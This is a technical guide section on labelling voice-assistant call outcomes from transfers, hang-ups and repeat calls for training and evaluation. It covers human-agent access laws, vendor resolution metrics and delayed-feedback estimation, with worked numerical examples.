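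1. At each step of the call, a model predicts how the call is likely to end and how long each ending will take. It uses evidence from the log, such as the recogniser's confidence scores and the number of times the caller has repeated a name.
2. For endings that involve an operator, the policy adds the current wait and the time the operator needs.
3. If the expected time remaining is longer than the time needed to reach an operator and get help now, the policy transfers the caller.

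Suppose VoiceDialer has just misheard a name. It has a 50% chance of connecting the caller after 40 more seconds, and a 50% chance of failing after 60 more seconds and transferring them to an operator. If reaching and speaking to an operator takes w seconds, staying with VoiceDialer takes 50 + 0.5w seconds on average, so transferring now is quicker if w is under 100.

The policy was tested by simulating it on logged calls, with assumed waits of up to two minutes. With no wait, every caller who eventually asked for an operator would have been transferred before asking. The share transferred before asking fell along an S-shaped curve as the assumed wait grew.

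The simulation assumed that operators gave immediate, accurate help, and that one more transfer didn't noticeably lengthen the queue. The second assumption would fail if a policy transferred many people at a busy hour. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) had already combined predictions about the dialogue with models of how queues form. A company can use such a combination to estimate how hiring operators or improving the assistant would change waiting times and the cost of each call.

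Horvitz and Paek also outline a model that puts a price on callers' frustration, their time in the queue, the operator's work, and the loss of a caller who hangs up. The company chooses these prices. If it prices only the operator's work, the cheapest policy is never to transfer anyone, which is also the best policy under a containment reward.

A model's forecast that a call will fail can also change sharply from one turn to the next, as Schmitt, Zgorzelski and Minker (2011) found in *Tackling a shilly-shally classifier for predicting task success in spoken dialogue interaction*. Waiting for several matching forecasts in a row made the decision more accurate. That delay makes sense for callers who haven't asked for a person, but callers who have asked shouldn't have to wait until the model also predicts failure.

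### Customers who could not reach a person

Complaints to the CFPB describe problems that a containment rate doesn't measure. One person received a notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The company's phone line kept asking for account details, which they couldn't give because they had no account, and its chat service told them to log in. A credit card customer whose payment was due that day made no progress with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. A person refinancing a home spent two weeks trying to reach a human about a credit report that lenders couldn't open, although the automated systems said it wasn't frozen.

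These complaints are customers' own accounts, some involve chat, and they can't show how common the problem is. The CFPB also notes that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive fees or negotiate, which gives some companies a further reason to prefer them. The bureau found that older customers and people whose first language isn't English may get stuck in such loops, according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*.

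An assistant can offer a human agent without connecting the customer to one. Elliott Advocacy's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a customer in a $125 dispute who was offered a human by a chatbot four times. She accepted each time but never reached one. A developer who rewarded the offer instead of the connection would score that conversation as four successes.

### Rules on access to a human agent

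California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) explains that these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for an agent during regular business hours, including by voice on telephone lines. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds and queues to an hour.

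An agent must be a natural person under the definition quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, so a transfer to a second bot doesn't count. Missing the 15-minute limit isn't automatically a violation. A company can meet the good-faith test by following commercially reasonable standards, according to National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. Only public prosecutors can enforce the act itself, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

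An earlier California law applies only to food delivery. If automation can't deal with a customer's problem, the platform must promptly connect them with a person, according to Customer Experience Dive.

New York City proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. Companies would have to let customers transfer to a person in a single step, such as by pressing a button or giving a voice command, or explain another way to reach someone if nobody is available. They couldn't make customers justify the request or go through more automated steps first, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). They would also have to keep records of the interactions for at least three years. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for repeated violations.

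The New York rule was still a proposal in early November 2026. National Law Review dates the public hearing to 19 November, while The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December. It is also unclear how far the rule could apply to banks, which federal law may exempt.

Other measures have advanced more slowly. The Illinois bill *HB3653*, introduced in the General Assembly in February 2025, would offer callers a human at the start of the call. In Congress, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 would make companies disclose where their agents are and tell customers about their right to a US-based one, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation refunds and rights to a human*.

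### The companies' case for containment

Companies reply that automation spares many callers a wait. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) accepts that chatbots handle large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, but warns that endless loops are especially harmful in urgent matters. Reports cited by the CFPB estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. Ruth got her delivery time in under a minute, and sending her to an agent would have cost the carrier money and lengthened the queue for Farida.

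A right to a human agent could also lengthen queues. Gartner warned that such rules might raise demand for human agents by as much as 30% over two years, according to CX Foundation (2026). According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls sooner to reach the next person. In March 2026, California's bill required a connection within five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised as too rigid. Lawmakers later relaxed the limits.

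A coalition led by the Chamber also asked legislators to let automated systems address a customer's concern before a human has to step in (CalChamber, 2026). The worked example gives this request some support. The threshold of 0.59 assumes that a caller whom the assistant fails gets no further help. If every such caller instead reaches an agent, and the failed attempt lowers the value by one point, letting the assistant try first is worth 10p + 3.7(1 − p). This exceeds 4.7 whenever p is above 0.16, a threshold that even billing disputes would narrowly exceed.

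This argument depends on callers reaching a human agent after the assistant fails. If only half of them do, and the rest count as failures with a 3-point penalty, the threshold rises to 0.45. The calculation also treats all callers alike. Someone who asks for a person at the greeting may find having to try the assistant first more annoying than a one-point penalty reflects, and may know that the assistant can't handle their problem.

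### Scoring a request

For each request, the developer should separately record what caused it and how the assistant responded. The cause determines whether to penalise earlier replies. The response gets its own score, which doesn't depend on whether the caller had a good reason for asking or simply prefers people.

| What happened | Effect on earlier replies | Score for the response |
|---|---|---|
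| The caller asks at the greeting, and the assistant transfers them at once | None | Good |
| The caller asks after two misheard numbers, and the assistant transfers them at once | Penalty for the recognition errors | Good |
| The caller asks at the greeting, and the assistant asks three more questions first | None | Poor |
| The caller asks to change a correctly stated delivery day, and the assistant repeats the day | None; record the missing function | Poor |

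The response score should cover the time and number of turns between the request and the caller joining the queue. The company also needs to measure time in the queue, partly because California's 15-minute limit starts at the request. But queue time depends mostly on staffing, so including it in the score would penalise the assistant for transferring callers at busy hours.

Asking callers why they want a person would help label the cause of the request, but it would delay them, and New York's rule would forbid making them answer. The human agent can record the reason instead, since the caller will explain it anyway. If the cause remains unclear, the developer should score only the assistant's response to the request.

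As with barge-ins, a detector that stays fixed during training should count the requests, so that the assistant can't increase its reward by failing to understand the word "agent". Developers should also search recordings for callers who repeated the word, because the log may contain only the last attempt, or none if the caller hung up first.

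## Interpreting a hang-up

When a caller barges in, stays silent or asks for a person, the call continues, and the caller's next action helps explain the event. A hang-up ends the call, so the developer has to infer its cause from what came before or wait to see whether the caller rings again.

### AT&T's "How May I Help You?" trial

AT&T had an experimental assistant answer real customer-care calls. It opened with "AT&T. How may I help you?" and tried to work out which of 14 services the caller wanted, such as placing a person-to-person call or getting credit for a misdialled number. Anything else needed an operator. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002) used 4,692 of these calls to train a program that predicts early in a call whether it will go wrong. Almost all the calls (97%) had five exchanges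 or fewer.

The researchers sorted the calls into four groups:

- Success: the system did what the caller asked.
- Hang-up: the caller left before the system had finished.
- Take-over: a human agent, who monitored every call, saw a problem and stepped in.
- Wrong task: the system completed the call but did something the caller hadn't asked for.

They then merged hang-ups, take-overs and wrong tasks into one "problematic" class, which made up about 33% of the calls. (In an earlier report on the trial, *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System*, Walker, Langkilde and colleagues put the share at 36% of 4,774 calls.) They acknowledged that the class was noisy because nobody can know why a caller hung up. The caller may be frustrated or dislike automation, or a child may have started crying. The take-overs were noisy too, since some agents may have stepped in sooner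 than others.

In one call from the trial, a caller asked for credit and explained that they had reached the wrong area code. The system didn't understand, and asked whether the problem was a wrong number, a bad connection or a call that was cut off. Humming impatiently, the caller said it was a wrong number, then hung up when the system asked which number they had dialled. As in Piotr's call, any penalty should apply to the earlier misunderstanding, not to the last question, which was reasonable.

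Counting hang-ups as failures was probably safer on this line than it would be on the parcel line. Here the system placed a call or gave a credit only at the end of the conversation, so a caller who hung up early got nothing, whereas Ruth, on the parcel line, already had her delivery time when she hung up.

Walker and colleagues trained the predictor on 3,825 calls and tested it on the other 867. The predictor used data the system logged automatically, such as the recognised words, the length of the caller's speech and the number of repeated questions. Guessing "success" every time would have been right for 67.1% of the test calls. The predictor was right for about 70% after one exchange, 78% to 80% after two, and up to 87% with the log of the whole call.

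### When a normal ending hides a failure

The predictor's mistakes after two exchanges were unevenly spread across the four groups:

| How the call ended | Calls in the test set | Share the predictor took for successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 582 (67.1%) | 94.1% |
| Wrong task | 108 (12.5%) | 68.5% |
| Take-over | 104 (12.0%) | 41.3% |
| Hang-up | 73 (8.4%) | 35.6% |

(The published table has 12.0% for wrong tasks and 12.5% for take-overs, but the counts show that these two percentages are the wrong way round.)

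Calls in which the system carried out the wrong task and ended normally were more common than hang-ups. The predictor missed about two-thirds of these calls. In one, a caller wanted to know how much their bill was, but the system misinterpreted the request as one to bill a phone call to another number. It asked for that number, asked what number to call, and said "Thank you," so the ending gave no sign of a failure.

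One possible explanation is that the training data contained too few wrong tasks, so Walker and colleagues trained another version on equal numbers of successes and wrong tasks. In a test with the same balance, it caught 79% of the wrong tasks but also flagged 39% of the successes. At those rates, it would catch 85 wrong tasks in the original test set and raise about 226 false alarms. The log contains some evidence of a wrong task, but too little to identify one reliably.

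Developers therefore can't treat a call as resolved just because the caller stayed to the end. The parcel line might rebook the wrong parcel, say goodbye and log a completed call. To score that call correctly, the developer has to compare what the caller asked for with what the system did. In the AT&T trial, people transcribed the calls and labelled the task each caller wanted, which made this comparison possible.

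### Why callers hang up

Most hang-ups have one of six causes, and each tends to leave different evidence:

| Cause | What to look for in the log and recording |
|---|---|
| The caller's need is met | The key part of the answer has played; the caller repeats a detail or says thank you |
| The caller gives up | Repeated questions, failed recognition or rejected confirmations shortly before the end |
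| Something interrupts the caller | A doorbell, a child or another voice; no recent errors |
| The caller dislikes automation | A hang-up during the greeting; earlier calls that ended the same way or in a request for a person |
| The line drops | A network error in the disconnect reason; gaps in the audio; a new call within a minute or so |
| The caller has the wrong number | A hang-up just after the company's name; no other calls from that number |

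The log may wrongly record a dropped line as a hang-up. The field that records who or what ended the call can help to tell them apart. For example, in conversation logs from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, the possible reasons for an outcome include "UserExit" and "SystemError". A reason such as "UserExit" shows that the user left, but not which of the other five causes applies. The field can also be wrong, because the platform may be unable to distinguish a phone losing its signal from a caller hanging up.

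The most useful fields to log are usually the last few replies, how much of each played, and whether any of them contained the answer. The developer should also log the time between the start of the final reply and the hang-up. Ruth hung up 1.8 seconds into "Would you like a text…", but she left because she had heard the delivery time in the previous reply. As with barge-ins, people take time to react, so a hang-up within a few tenths of a second of the start of a new reply almost certainly has an earlier cause.

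Some causes remain hard to tell apart. A caller may hang up during the greeting because they dislike automation or because they dialled the wrong number. If the greeting includes a notice such as "Snow has delayed all deliveries in the north until Friday", a caller may also hang up because it told them what they needed to know. Developers should separate hang-ups during such a notice from those during an ordinary greeting.

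A caller who was interrupted can look like one who gave up. Suppose the assistant asks for a tracking number, the doorbell rings and the caller hangs up without speaking. If the recording doesn't pick up the bell, the log shows only an unanswered question and a hang-up. The developer should label that hang-up as unknown, because the caller might have been confused or interrupted.

### Predictors of problem calls

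Later researchers tried to spot trouble before the caller left, so that a human agent could step in. Kim (2007), in *Online Call Quality Monitoring for Automating Agent-Based Call Centers*, used about 10,000 calls to a customer-service line in the mailing business. The method reduces each thing the caller says to one of 38 meanings, which include "timeout" and "no match". One statistical model learns which sequences are common in good calls, and another learns which are common in bad ones. After each turn, the program calculates

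score = log [P(responses so far | good call) ÷ P(responses so far | bad call)].

The score falls when the responses look more like those in bad calls. In Kim's test, the program raised an alarm when the score dropped below −1.1. It classified 83.0% of calls correctly, using only the responses up to each point in the call. With complete logs, the best classifier classified 94.2% correctly.

On average, the score kept falling as bad calls went on but changed little during good ones. Kim concluded that the responses contained no strong clue that a call was going well. A developer who wants to tell when a satisfied caller has hung up therefore needs more than the absence of errors, such as a record that the answer played.

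Kim's accuracy figures don't show how well the program recognises contented callers, because the labels came from fixed rules. A call counted as bad if the caller hung up before an approved end point or asked for a person. Ruth's call would probably have counted as bad, and a program that classified it as good would have lost accuracy. Kim also removed calls with fewer than three exchanges, which would exclude many people who hang up at the greeting.

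*When calls go wrong* (Herm, Schmitt and Liscombe, 2008) combined log data with signs of emotion in the caller's voice. Its model classified 79.22% of calls correctly after four turns, but including the emotional signs didn't significantly improve accuracy. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on anger in a caller's voice to identify which hang-ups are complaints.

A predictor's forecast can also change from one turn to the next, so a developer who labels a hang-up from the last forecast alone might have given it the opposite label one turn earlier. Schmitt and colleagues reduced this problem by waiting for several matching forecasts. They also developed a measure of the predictor's confidence to choose the best moment for a decision. Several matching forecasts are better evidence than one, but a caller may hang up before the predictor has made them.

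In *WITcHCRafT*, Schmitt, Bertrand and colleagues describe a program for replaying calls and viewing a predictor's forecast at every turn. For calls to an internet support line, they labelled transfers to an operator as problematic and completed calls as non-problematic. Under these definitions, a call in which the caller hangs up partway through belongs to neither class.

A developer can avoid guessing why callers hung up by leaving those calls out of the training data. A predictor trained on the remaining calls can still estimate whether a hang-up came from a call that was going badly. But the estimate may be poor if people who hang up behave differently from those who stay, so the developer should check it against some hang-ups with known outcomes.

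### Good abandonment

The favourable reading of a hang-up has a close parallel in web search. Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for when a user leaves without clicking a result because the results page has already met their need. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast at the top of the page and leave. Without a click, such a search can look like a failure, as if none of the results were worth opening.

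Whether a hang-up can be good depends on what the caller wants. Someone who asks for a delivery time can leave as soon as they hear it, but someone who wants a refund usually has to stay until the assistant has filed the claim, even if it has already explained the refund policy perfectly. Developers should therefore assume that a hang-up may indicate success only if it comes after the point at which the caller's need could be met. They can mark this point as they do for barge-ins.

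A call log can record how many seconds of an answer played, whereas a search engine may have no record of whether the user looked at the forecast on a results page. But the call log doesn't show whether the caller understood the answer. Dissatisfaction also takes longer to detect by phone, because a searcher can type a new query at once, while a caller has to ring back and may not do so until the next day.

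### What the timing of a hang-up adds

An invented example shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose the parcel line resolves 70% of its calls. Callers hang up just after the answer in 50% of resolved calls and 20% of unresolved ones. They hang up just after a reprompt, such as "Sorry, I didn't hear anything", in 2% of resolved calls and 30% of unresolved ones. Out of 1,000 calls, 700 are resolved and 300 are not:

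| How the call ends | Resolved | Unresolved | Chance that the call was resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang-up just after the answer | 350 | 60 | 85% |
| Hang-up just after a reprompt | 14 | 90 | 13% |
| Any other ending | 336 | 150 | 69% |

The chance for a hang-up just after the answer comes from Bayes' rule:

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.35 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.85.

If the log recorded only that the caller hung up, the developer would see 514 hang-ups, 364 of them (71%) from resolved calls. Of all calls, 70% were resolved, so on this line a hang-up alone is almost useless for judging whether a call was resolved. Nearly all the useful information is in its timing. A penalty on every hang-up would fall on resolved calls more than twice as often as on unresolved ones.

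The result also depends on what people are calling about. Suppose the line resolves only 30% of calls about damaged goods and the other percentages stay the same. The chance that a call was resolved is then 52%, instead of 85%, if the caller hangs up just after the answer, and 3% if the caller hangs up just after a reprompt. Developers should estimate these chances separately for each type of call.

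To replace these invented percentages with real ones, a developer needs calls with known outcomes. Checking 400 calls on this line would give about 280 resolved and 120 unresolved. With only 120 unresolved calls, the true value of the 20% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 27%, so the 85% could be anywhere from 81% to 90%. The 2% figure is less reliable because it would be based on about six calls. If its true value were 1%, a call that ended in a hang-up after a reprompt would have a 7% chance of having been resolved, and if it were 4%, a 24% chance.

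The 60 unresolved calls in the first row include calls like Owen's, which look the same as Ruth's in any timing data. The developer can give Owen's and Ruth's calls each an 85% chance of resolution, which is right on average for the group, but can't tell which of the two was resolved.

The calculation also depends on what counts as an answer. If evasive replies count, the first row will include callers who hung up in frustration after hearing one. Before calculating, the developer should therefore check the words each caller heard against the checklist used for Amir's refund.

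### How companies count a caller who leaves

Companies that sell voice assistants also have to decide what it means when a customer leaves, sometimes because their prices depend on it. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, handles chats, emails and phone calls. For chats, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom confirms that this includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them.

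The rule for phone calls is broader. Intercom charges $1.99 if a caller asks a question, receives at least one answer based on the company's content, and then disconnects, "or the call is disconnected for any reason". Intercom's *Fin Voice FAQs* gives the same definition and a maximum call length of 29.5 minutes, after which the call ends automatically unless the company has arranged a transfer. As worded, the rule would apply to dropped calls and calls that reached the time limit, if Fin had already given an answer.

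Intercom doesn't charge for a resolution when the caller asks for a person or abandons the call during a transfer. It says Fin also passes customers to a human when Fin detects frustration, and it doesn't charge for that either. In chat, it doesn't count a resolution when a customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question, because Fin's last message wasn't an answer. Intercom also cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but doesn't explain how that applies to someone who calls back.

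On the parcel line, Intercom's phone rule would give the same result as containment, counting Ruth's and Owen's calls but not Farida's. In the worked example, 410 callers left just after the answer, and the 60 whose calls were unresolved would add $119.40 to the bill. The rule is simple to bill by, and most of the 410 did get what they needed, but as a training label it would mark the 60 unresolved calls as successes, just as containment would.

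Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* separates "resolved confirmed", where the user says the conversation succeeded, from "resolved implied", where the system infers success. For assistants that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session counts as resolved implied if it times out while no step is waiting for the user's input. A session counts as abandoned if it times out after 30 minutes without being resolved or escalated. Silence can therefore count as success or abandonment, depending on whether it follows an answer or a question. Microsoft doesn't say how these rules apply to a telephone hang-up.

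Under one definition, a session counts as escalated once the assistant starts a transfer, whether or not the user reaches an agent. A caller who hangs up while waiting for an agent therefore counts as escalated rather than abandoned. A developer who wants to count every caller who left without help has to check both groups.

Zendesk, another customer-service software company, has moved away from a single measure. For text messaging, it counts a conversation as an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the assistant's response was relevant, according to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Changes that began on 18 May 2026 separate contained resolutions from verified ones across messaging, email and voice, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*. Zendesk says a language model checks the verified ones. It made the changes partly because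 customers were confused about which conversations it charged for.

This check could catch an irrelevant answer or a question that the assistant ignored, but it couldn't distinguish Ruth's call from Owen's from transcripts alone. Transcripts also omit evidence that a recording may contain. Intercom's automatic call scoring reads only the transcript, so the company tells customers to have people judge tone of voice, background noise and interruptions.

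Some customers have found assumed resolutions unreliable. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, a customer reviewed four weeks of support tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and received credit for resolving 16, but the customer judged nine of those unsolved. That leaves seven, or 17.5% of the tickets, instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) This is one company's small sample of written tickets, so it can't show how often the rule is wrong on phone calls.

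Another customer asked Intercom in May 2026 to report how many people make contact again after an assumed resolution. The request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, argues that even a customer who confirms that an answer worked may later find that it didn't. Intercom has marked the request as released. On a telephone line, the equivalent is a repeat call, which could show that Owen still needed help after he hung up.

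## Using repeat calls to find out whether a call was resolved

Owen hung up planning to drive to the depot. Suppose he finds out that evening that the depot doesn't hand parcels to customers, and rings the parcel line again to ask for a different day. The log of his first call still looks exactly like Ruth's, but the second call shows that he didn't get what he needed from the first, so the developer can label the first call as unresolved.

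Many companies already count repeat calls to measure first-contact resolution, the share of issues settled in the first contact. Using these counts as training labels takes more care, because an error that barely changes a company's average can still mislabel thousands of calls.

### From a second call to a label

1. Identify the caller. The telephone number is the easiest thing to match, but people ring back from other phones. SQM Group, which sells call-centre surveys, points out that a system matching on numbers can't trace these calls and so doesn't count them as repeats. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, estimated repeat rates from a bank's call records using only half of the calls, because the records didn't identify the other callers. A tracking or account number works better, since callers give the same one from any phone.

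2. Match the matter. Webster, in *First Call Resolution (FCR)*, describes a call-centre dashboard with two measures. One counts any second call from the same number, and the other compares summaries of the calls to see whether they concern the same issue. Somebody has to set how similar two summaries must be. If the threshold is too low, two separate collections for Joan's shop become one matter. If it is too high, Owen's "When will it come?" and "Can I change the day?" become two.

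3. Choose a window. There is no standard length. Kustomer's *Repeat Contact Rate* gives 7 to 30 days as typical, Fini's *First contact resolution (FCR)* says most teams use 7 to 14, and Atlassian recommends at least 24 to 48 hours. All three are software vendors offering rules of thumb. The window should also depend on what the assistant promised. A caller who hears that a parcel will come in ten days has little reason to ring before then, so a seven-day window would make that reply look successful even if the parcel never arrived.

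4. Include other channels. First-call resolution covers only the telephone, while first-contact resolution, as Fini explains, also covers chat, email and messaging. A carrier should add visits to its depots and a bank visits to its branches. Otherwise, a caller who gives up on the telephone and gets help at a counter looks resolved.

5. Label the earlier call. If a matching contact arrives within the window, the developer labels the earlier call as probably unresolved. If none arrives, the label should be "no repeat", which is weaker than "resolved". When somebody rings three times about one parcel, the first two calls get the unresolved label and the third has to wait for its own window to close.

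A label based on repeat calls applies to the whole call, so to find the reply that failed, the developer must still use interruptions, silences and requests to speak to a person.

Surveys define the same measure differently. SQM Group's *First Call Resolution Rate Calculation* counts a call as a first-call resolution only if the customer says that it resolved the matter, that they called only once, and that they didn't use another channel afterwards.

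### How each choice changes the rate

In an invented example, 1,000 people each make a first call to the parcel line about an issue. Within seven days, 150 of them call again from the same number, 90 about the same issue and 60 about a new one. Another 20 call about the same issue from a different phone, and 30 use chat or go to a depot. In the second week, 25 more come back about the same issue.

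| What counts as a repeat | Repeats | Measured resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Any call from the same number within 7 days | 150 | 85.0% |
| Only calls about the same matter | 90 | 91.0% |
| The same, plus calls from other numbers | 110 | 89.0% |
| The same, plus chat and depot visits | 140 | 86.0% |
| The same, within 14 days | 165 | 83.5% |

The first and fourth rows are only one point apart, but they count different callers. The first includes 60 callers who had a new matter and leaves out 50 who came back by another route. A manager might accept either figure, but labels based on the first row would be wrong for 110 calls that are labeled correctly using the fourth.

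The window has just as large an effect in practice. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) report a randomised test by their company, T-Tech, in text-chat support for a referral programme. The test compared an agent built on a trained language model with an older bot that followed set procedures.

| Customers made contact again within | Older bot | New agent | Difference |
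|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 3.7 points |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 5.2 points |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.9 points |

If every further contact meant that the first had failed, the older bot's resolution rate would be 74%, 66% or 57%, depending on the window. The improvement looks nearly twice as large at 48 hours as at five days. Some of the gain at 48 hours may have come from customers who still returned, but later. Fini advises companies to set the window in advance and record the date of any change to it, so that nobody mistakes a shorter window for better service.

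### Where the labels go wrong

When a caller gives up for good, the call looks resolved. If Owen had stayed at home to wait for the parcel, or written it off, he would not have called the carrier again. Kustomer calls the repeat contact rate the "direct inverse" of first-contact resolution, so that 70% resolution means about 30% repeats. This is true only if every customer with an unresolved problem comes back.

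Joan rings several times a week about different parcels, so a count based on her number would label most of her calls as unresolved. Matching calls by matter fixes this, but some matters are neither clearly new nor clearly the same. Customer Experience Insight reports a study by Gartner in which 45% of repeat contacts concerned underlying questions or clarifications that the company could have dealt with the first time. If Ruth rings on Friday to ask where the driver will take her parcel while she is out, she is asking for the part of reply 4 that she cut off. Her first call gave her a correct delivery time but not this detail, which she turned out to need. The developer should label such calls separately, because they are good evidence of what a reply should include but don't reliably indicate that its answer was wrong.

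A customer can also call again after a correct reply because something went wrong later. If the van breaks down on Friday morning, Ruth will ring again about the same parcel, even though the assistant told her everything the carrier knew on Thursday. Delivery records let the developer separate these calls from the rest. McKinsey describes other causes outside the reply. At an energy company, part-time agents, who had less access to coaching than full-time staff, were more likely to have high repeat rates. In another example, customers almost stopped ringing about appointments once they could book and change them online.

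When several people in a household or office share a phone number, a second person's call can look like a repeat of the first person's, which makes the first call look unresolved. When a caller withholds their number, as Leila did, a system that matches calls by number will never find a repeat, so the call will always look resolved. The developer should leave such calls out unless the caller gave a tracking or account number. However, leaving them out will bias the sample if people who withhold their numbers tend to have different problems from other callers.

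### Estimating the share resolved

Repeat calls can show how many calls in a group were resolved, even when they can't show which ones. Suppose 1,000 calls end in ambiguous hang-ups, where the caller left just after an answer, and 180 of these callers (18%) ring again about the same matter within 14 days. The developer has also audited a separate sample by listening to calls and asking the callers afterwards. In that sample, 6% of callers with resolved calls rang again, compared with 45% of those with unresolved calls. All these figures are invented.

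If p is the share of ambiguous calls that were resolved, then

0.18 = 0.06p + 0.45(1 − p),

which gives

p = (0.45 − 0.18) ÷ (0.45 − 0.06) ≈ 0.69.

About 692 of the calls were resolved and 308 were not. Treating every call without a repeat as resolved would have given a resolution rate of 82% instead of about 69%. The estimate is too high because it includes 169 unresolved calls where the caller never rang back, and leaves out only 42 resolved calls where the caller did.

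By the same numbers, a repeat call raises the chance that a given first call was unresolved from 31% to 77%. The lack of a repeat call is much weaker evidence, since it raises the chance that the first call was resolved only from 69% to 79%.

The estimate assumes that ambiguous calls lead to repeats at the audited rates. It changes considerably if they don't:

| Resolved callers who ring again | Unresolved callers who ring again | Estimated share resolved |
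|---|---|---|
| 6% | 45% | 69% |
| 3% | 45% | 64% |
| 10% | 45% | 77% |
| 6% | 60% | 78% |
| 6% | 30% | 50% |

The last row is a serious possibility. Many of the unresolved calls in an audit are probably obvious breakdowns, after which it makes sense to call again. A caller who hangs up with an unresolved problem after an apparently complete answer may conclude that the company has nothing more to offer. If these callers call back less often than the audited ones, 69% is too high.

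The results of an audit of easy calls may also not hold for hard ones. In *Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (2024), researchers read transcripts of 200 contacts that their method scored as highly complex and 200 that it scored as simple. They judged 26% of the complex contacts resolved, compared with 85% of the simple ones. They didn't measure repeat calls, but with outcomes so different, the two groups probably called back at different rates. Their standard was also stricter than a repeat-call label. They counted a contact as unresolved if it ended with a ticket or a planned follow-up call, even though the company might settle the matter later without hearing from the customer again.

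The 45% is also subject to sampling error. If the audit included only 120 unresolved calls, the true value could plausibly be between 36% and 54%, and that uncertainty alone would put the estimate anywhere from 60% to 75%.

Matching errors distort the estimate less if they affect the audited and ambiguous calls equally. If the system misses one repeat in five, the 18% falls to 14.4%, and the estimate rises from 69% to 78% when the audited rates come from perfect matching. If the developer measures the audited rates with the same faulty system, they fall to 4.8% and 36%, and the estimate returns to 69%. The developer should therefore use the same matching procedure and window for both sets of calls.

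The best check is to ask a random sample of the ambiguous callers. Call Centre Helper's *First Contact Resolution* suggests sending customers a summary a few days after the contact and letting them reopen the case if they aren't satisfied. The delay gives people like Owen time to discover that they still need help, but if a customer ignores the message, we still don't know whether the call was resolved.

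### Training before all the labels arrive

With a 14-day window, the newest complete labels describe the assistant as it was two weeks ago. Advertisers have the same problem, because a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) explains that a model trained on recent clicks learns from incomplete outcomes, while one that waits for complete outcomes falls behind changes in what users want. According to *Personalized Interpolation* (2025), a model that waits seven days may be obsolete by the time it is trained.

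On a telephone line, the evidence of failure arrives late. A satisfied caller doesn't call back, and on the first day looks the same as a dissatisfied caller who hasn't called back yet. In advertising, the evidence of success arrives late instead. Gigli and Stella (2024), citing earlier work by Olivier Chapelle, note that advertisers see a purchase only after a delay and never see a decision not to buy.

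*Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) jointly estimates whether a purchase will ever happen and how long it will take if it does. The model treats a missing purchase as a real negative once much more time has passed than the predicted delay, but an example has almost no influence on training while it is too early to tell.

For repeat calls, let q be the chance that a caller will ever ring again about the matter. Suppose those who do ring again have the same chance of doing so each day, so that their delays follow an exponential distribution with daily rate λ. The chance that e days pass without a repeat is then

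1 − q + q·exp(−λe).

The first term, 1 − q, covers callers who will never ring again, and the rest covers those who will ring later. A caller who rings again after d days contributes q·λ·exp(−λd) to the likelihood. Training fits q and λ to the repeats and silences so far, and both can vary with the features of a call.

Suppose the 180 repeats from the earlier example take two days on average, whether or not the first call was resolved:

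| Days since the call | Callers who have rung again | Callers still to ring | Chance that a call with no repeat so far was resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 180 | 69% |
| 1 | 71 | 109 | 73% |
| 4 | 156 | 24 | 78% |
| 14 | 180 | 0 | 79% |

If a developer waited one day and then labelled every call without a repeat as resolved, the labels would miss 109 repeats that were still to come. Using the first day's repeat rate of 7.1% in the mixture equation would make 97% of the calls appear resolved, because the audited rates cover 14 days. The developer can instead use the probabilities in the last column as labels. A call with no repeat after one day would be labelled as having a 73% chance of resolution, and the developer can revise that figure as time passes or if the caller rings back.

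*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses importance weights, which make some examples count more than others. In the parcel example, 39% of the eventual repeats have arrived after one day, so each of those would count about 2.5 times and each call without a repeat so far about 0.88 times. The weighted totals are then 180 calls with a repeat and 820 without, the same as after two weeks. Yasui and Fujita report that their method did better than an existing one on stored data and in live advertising.

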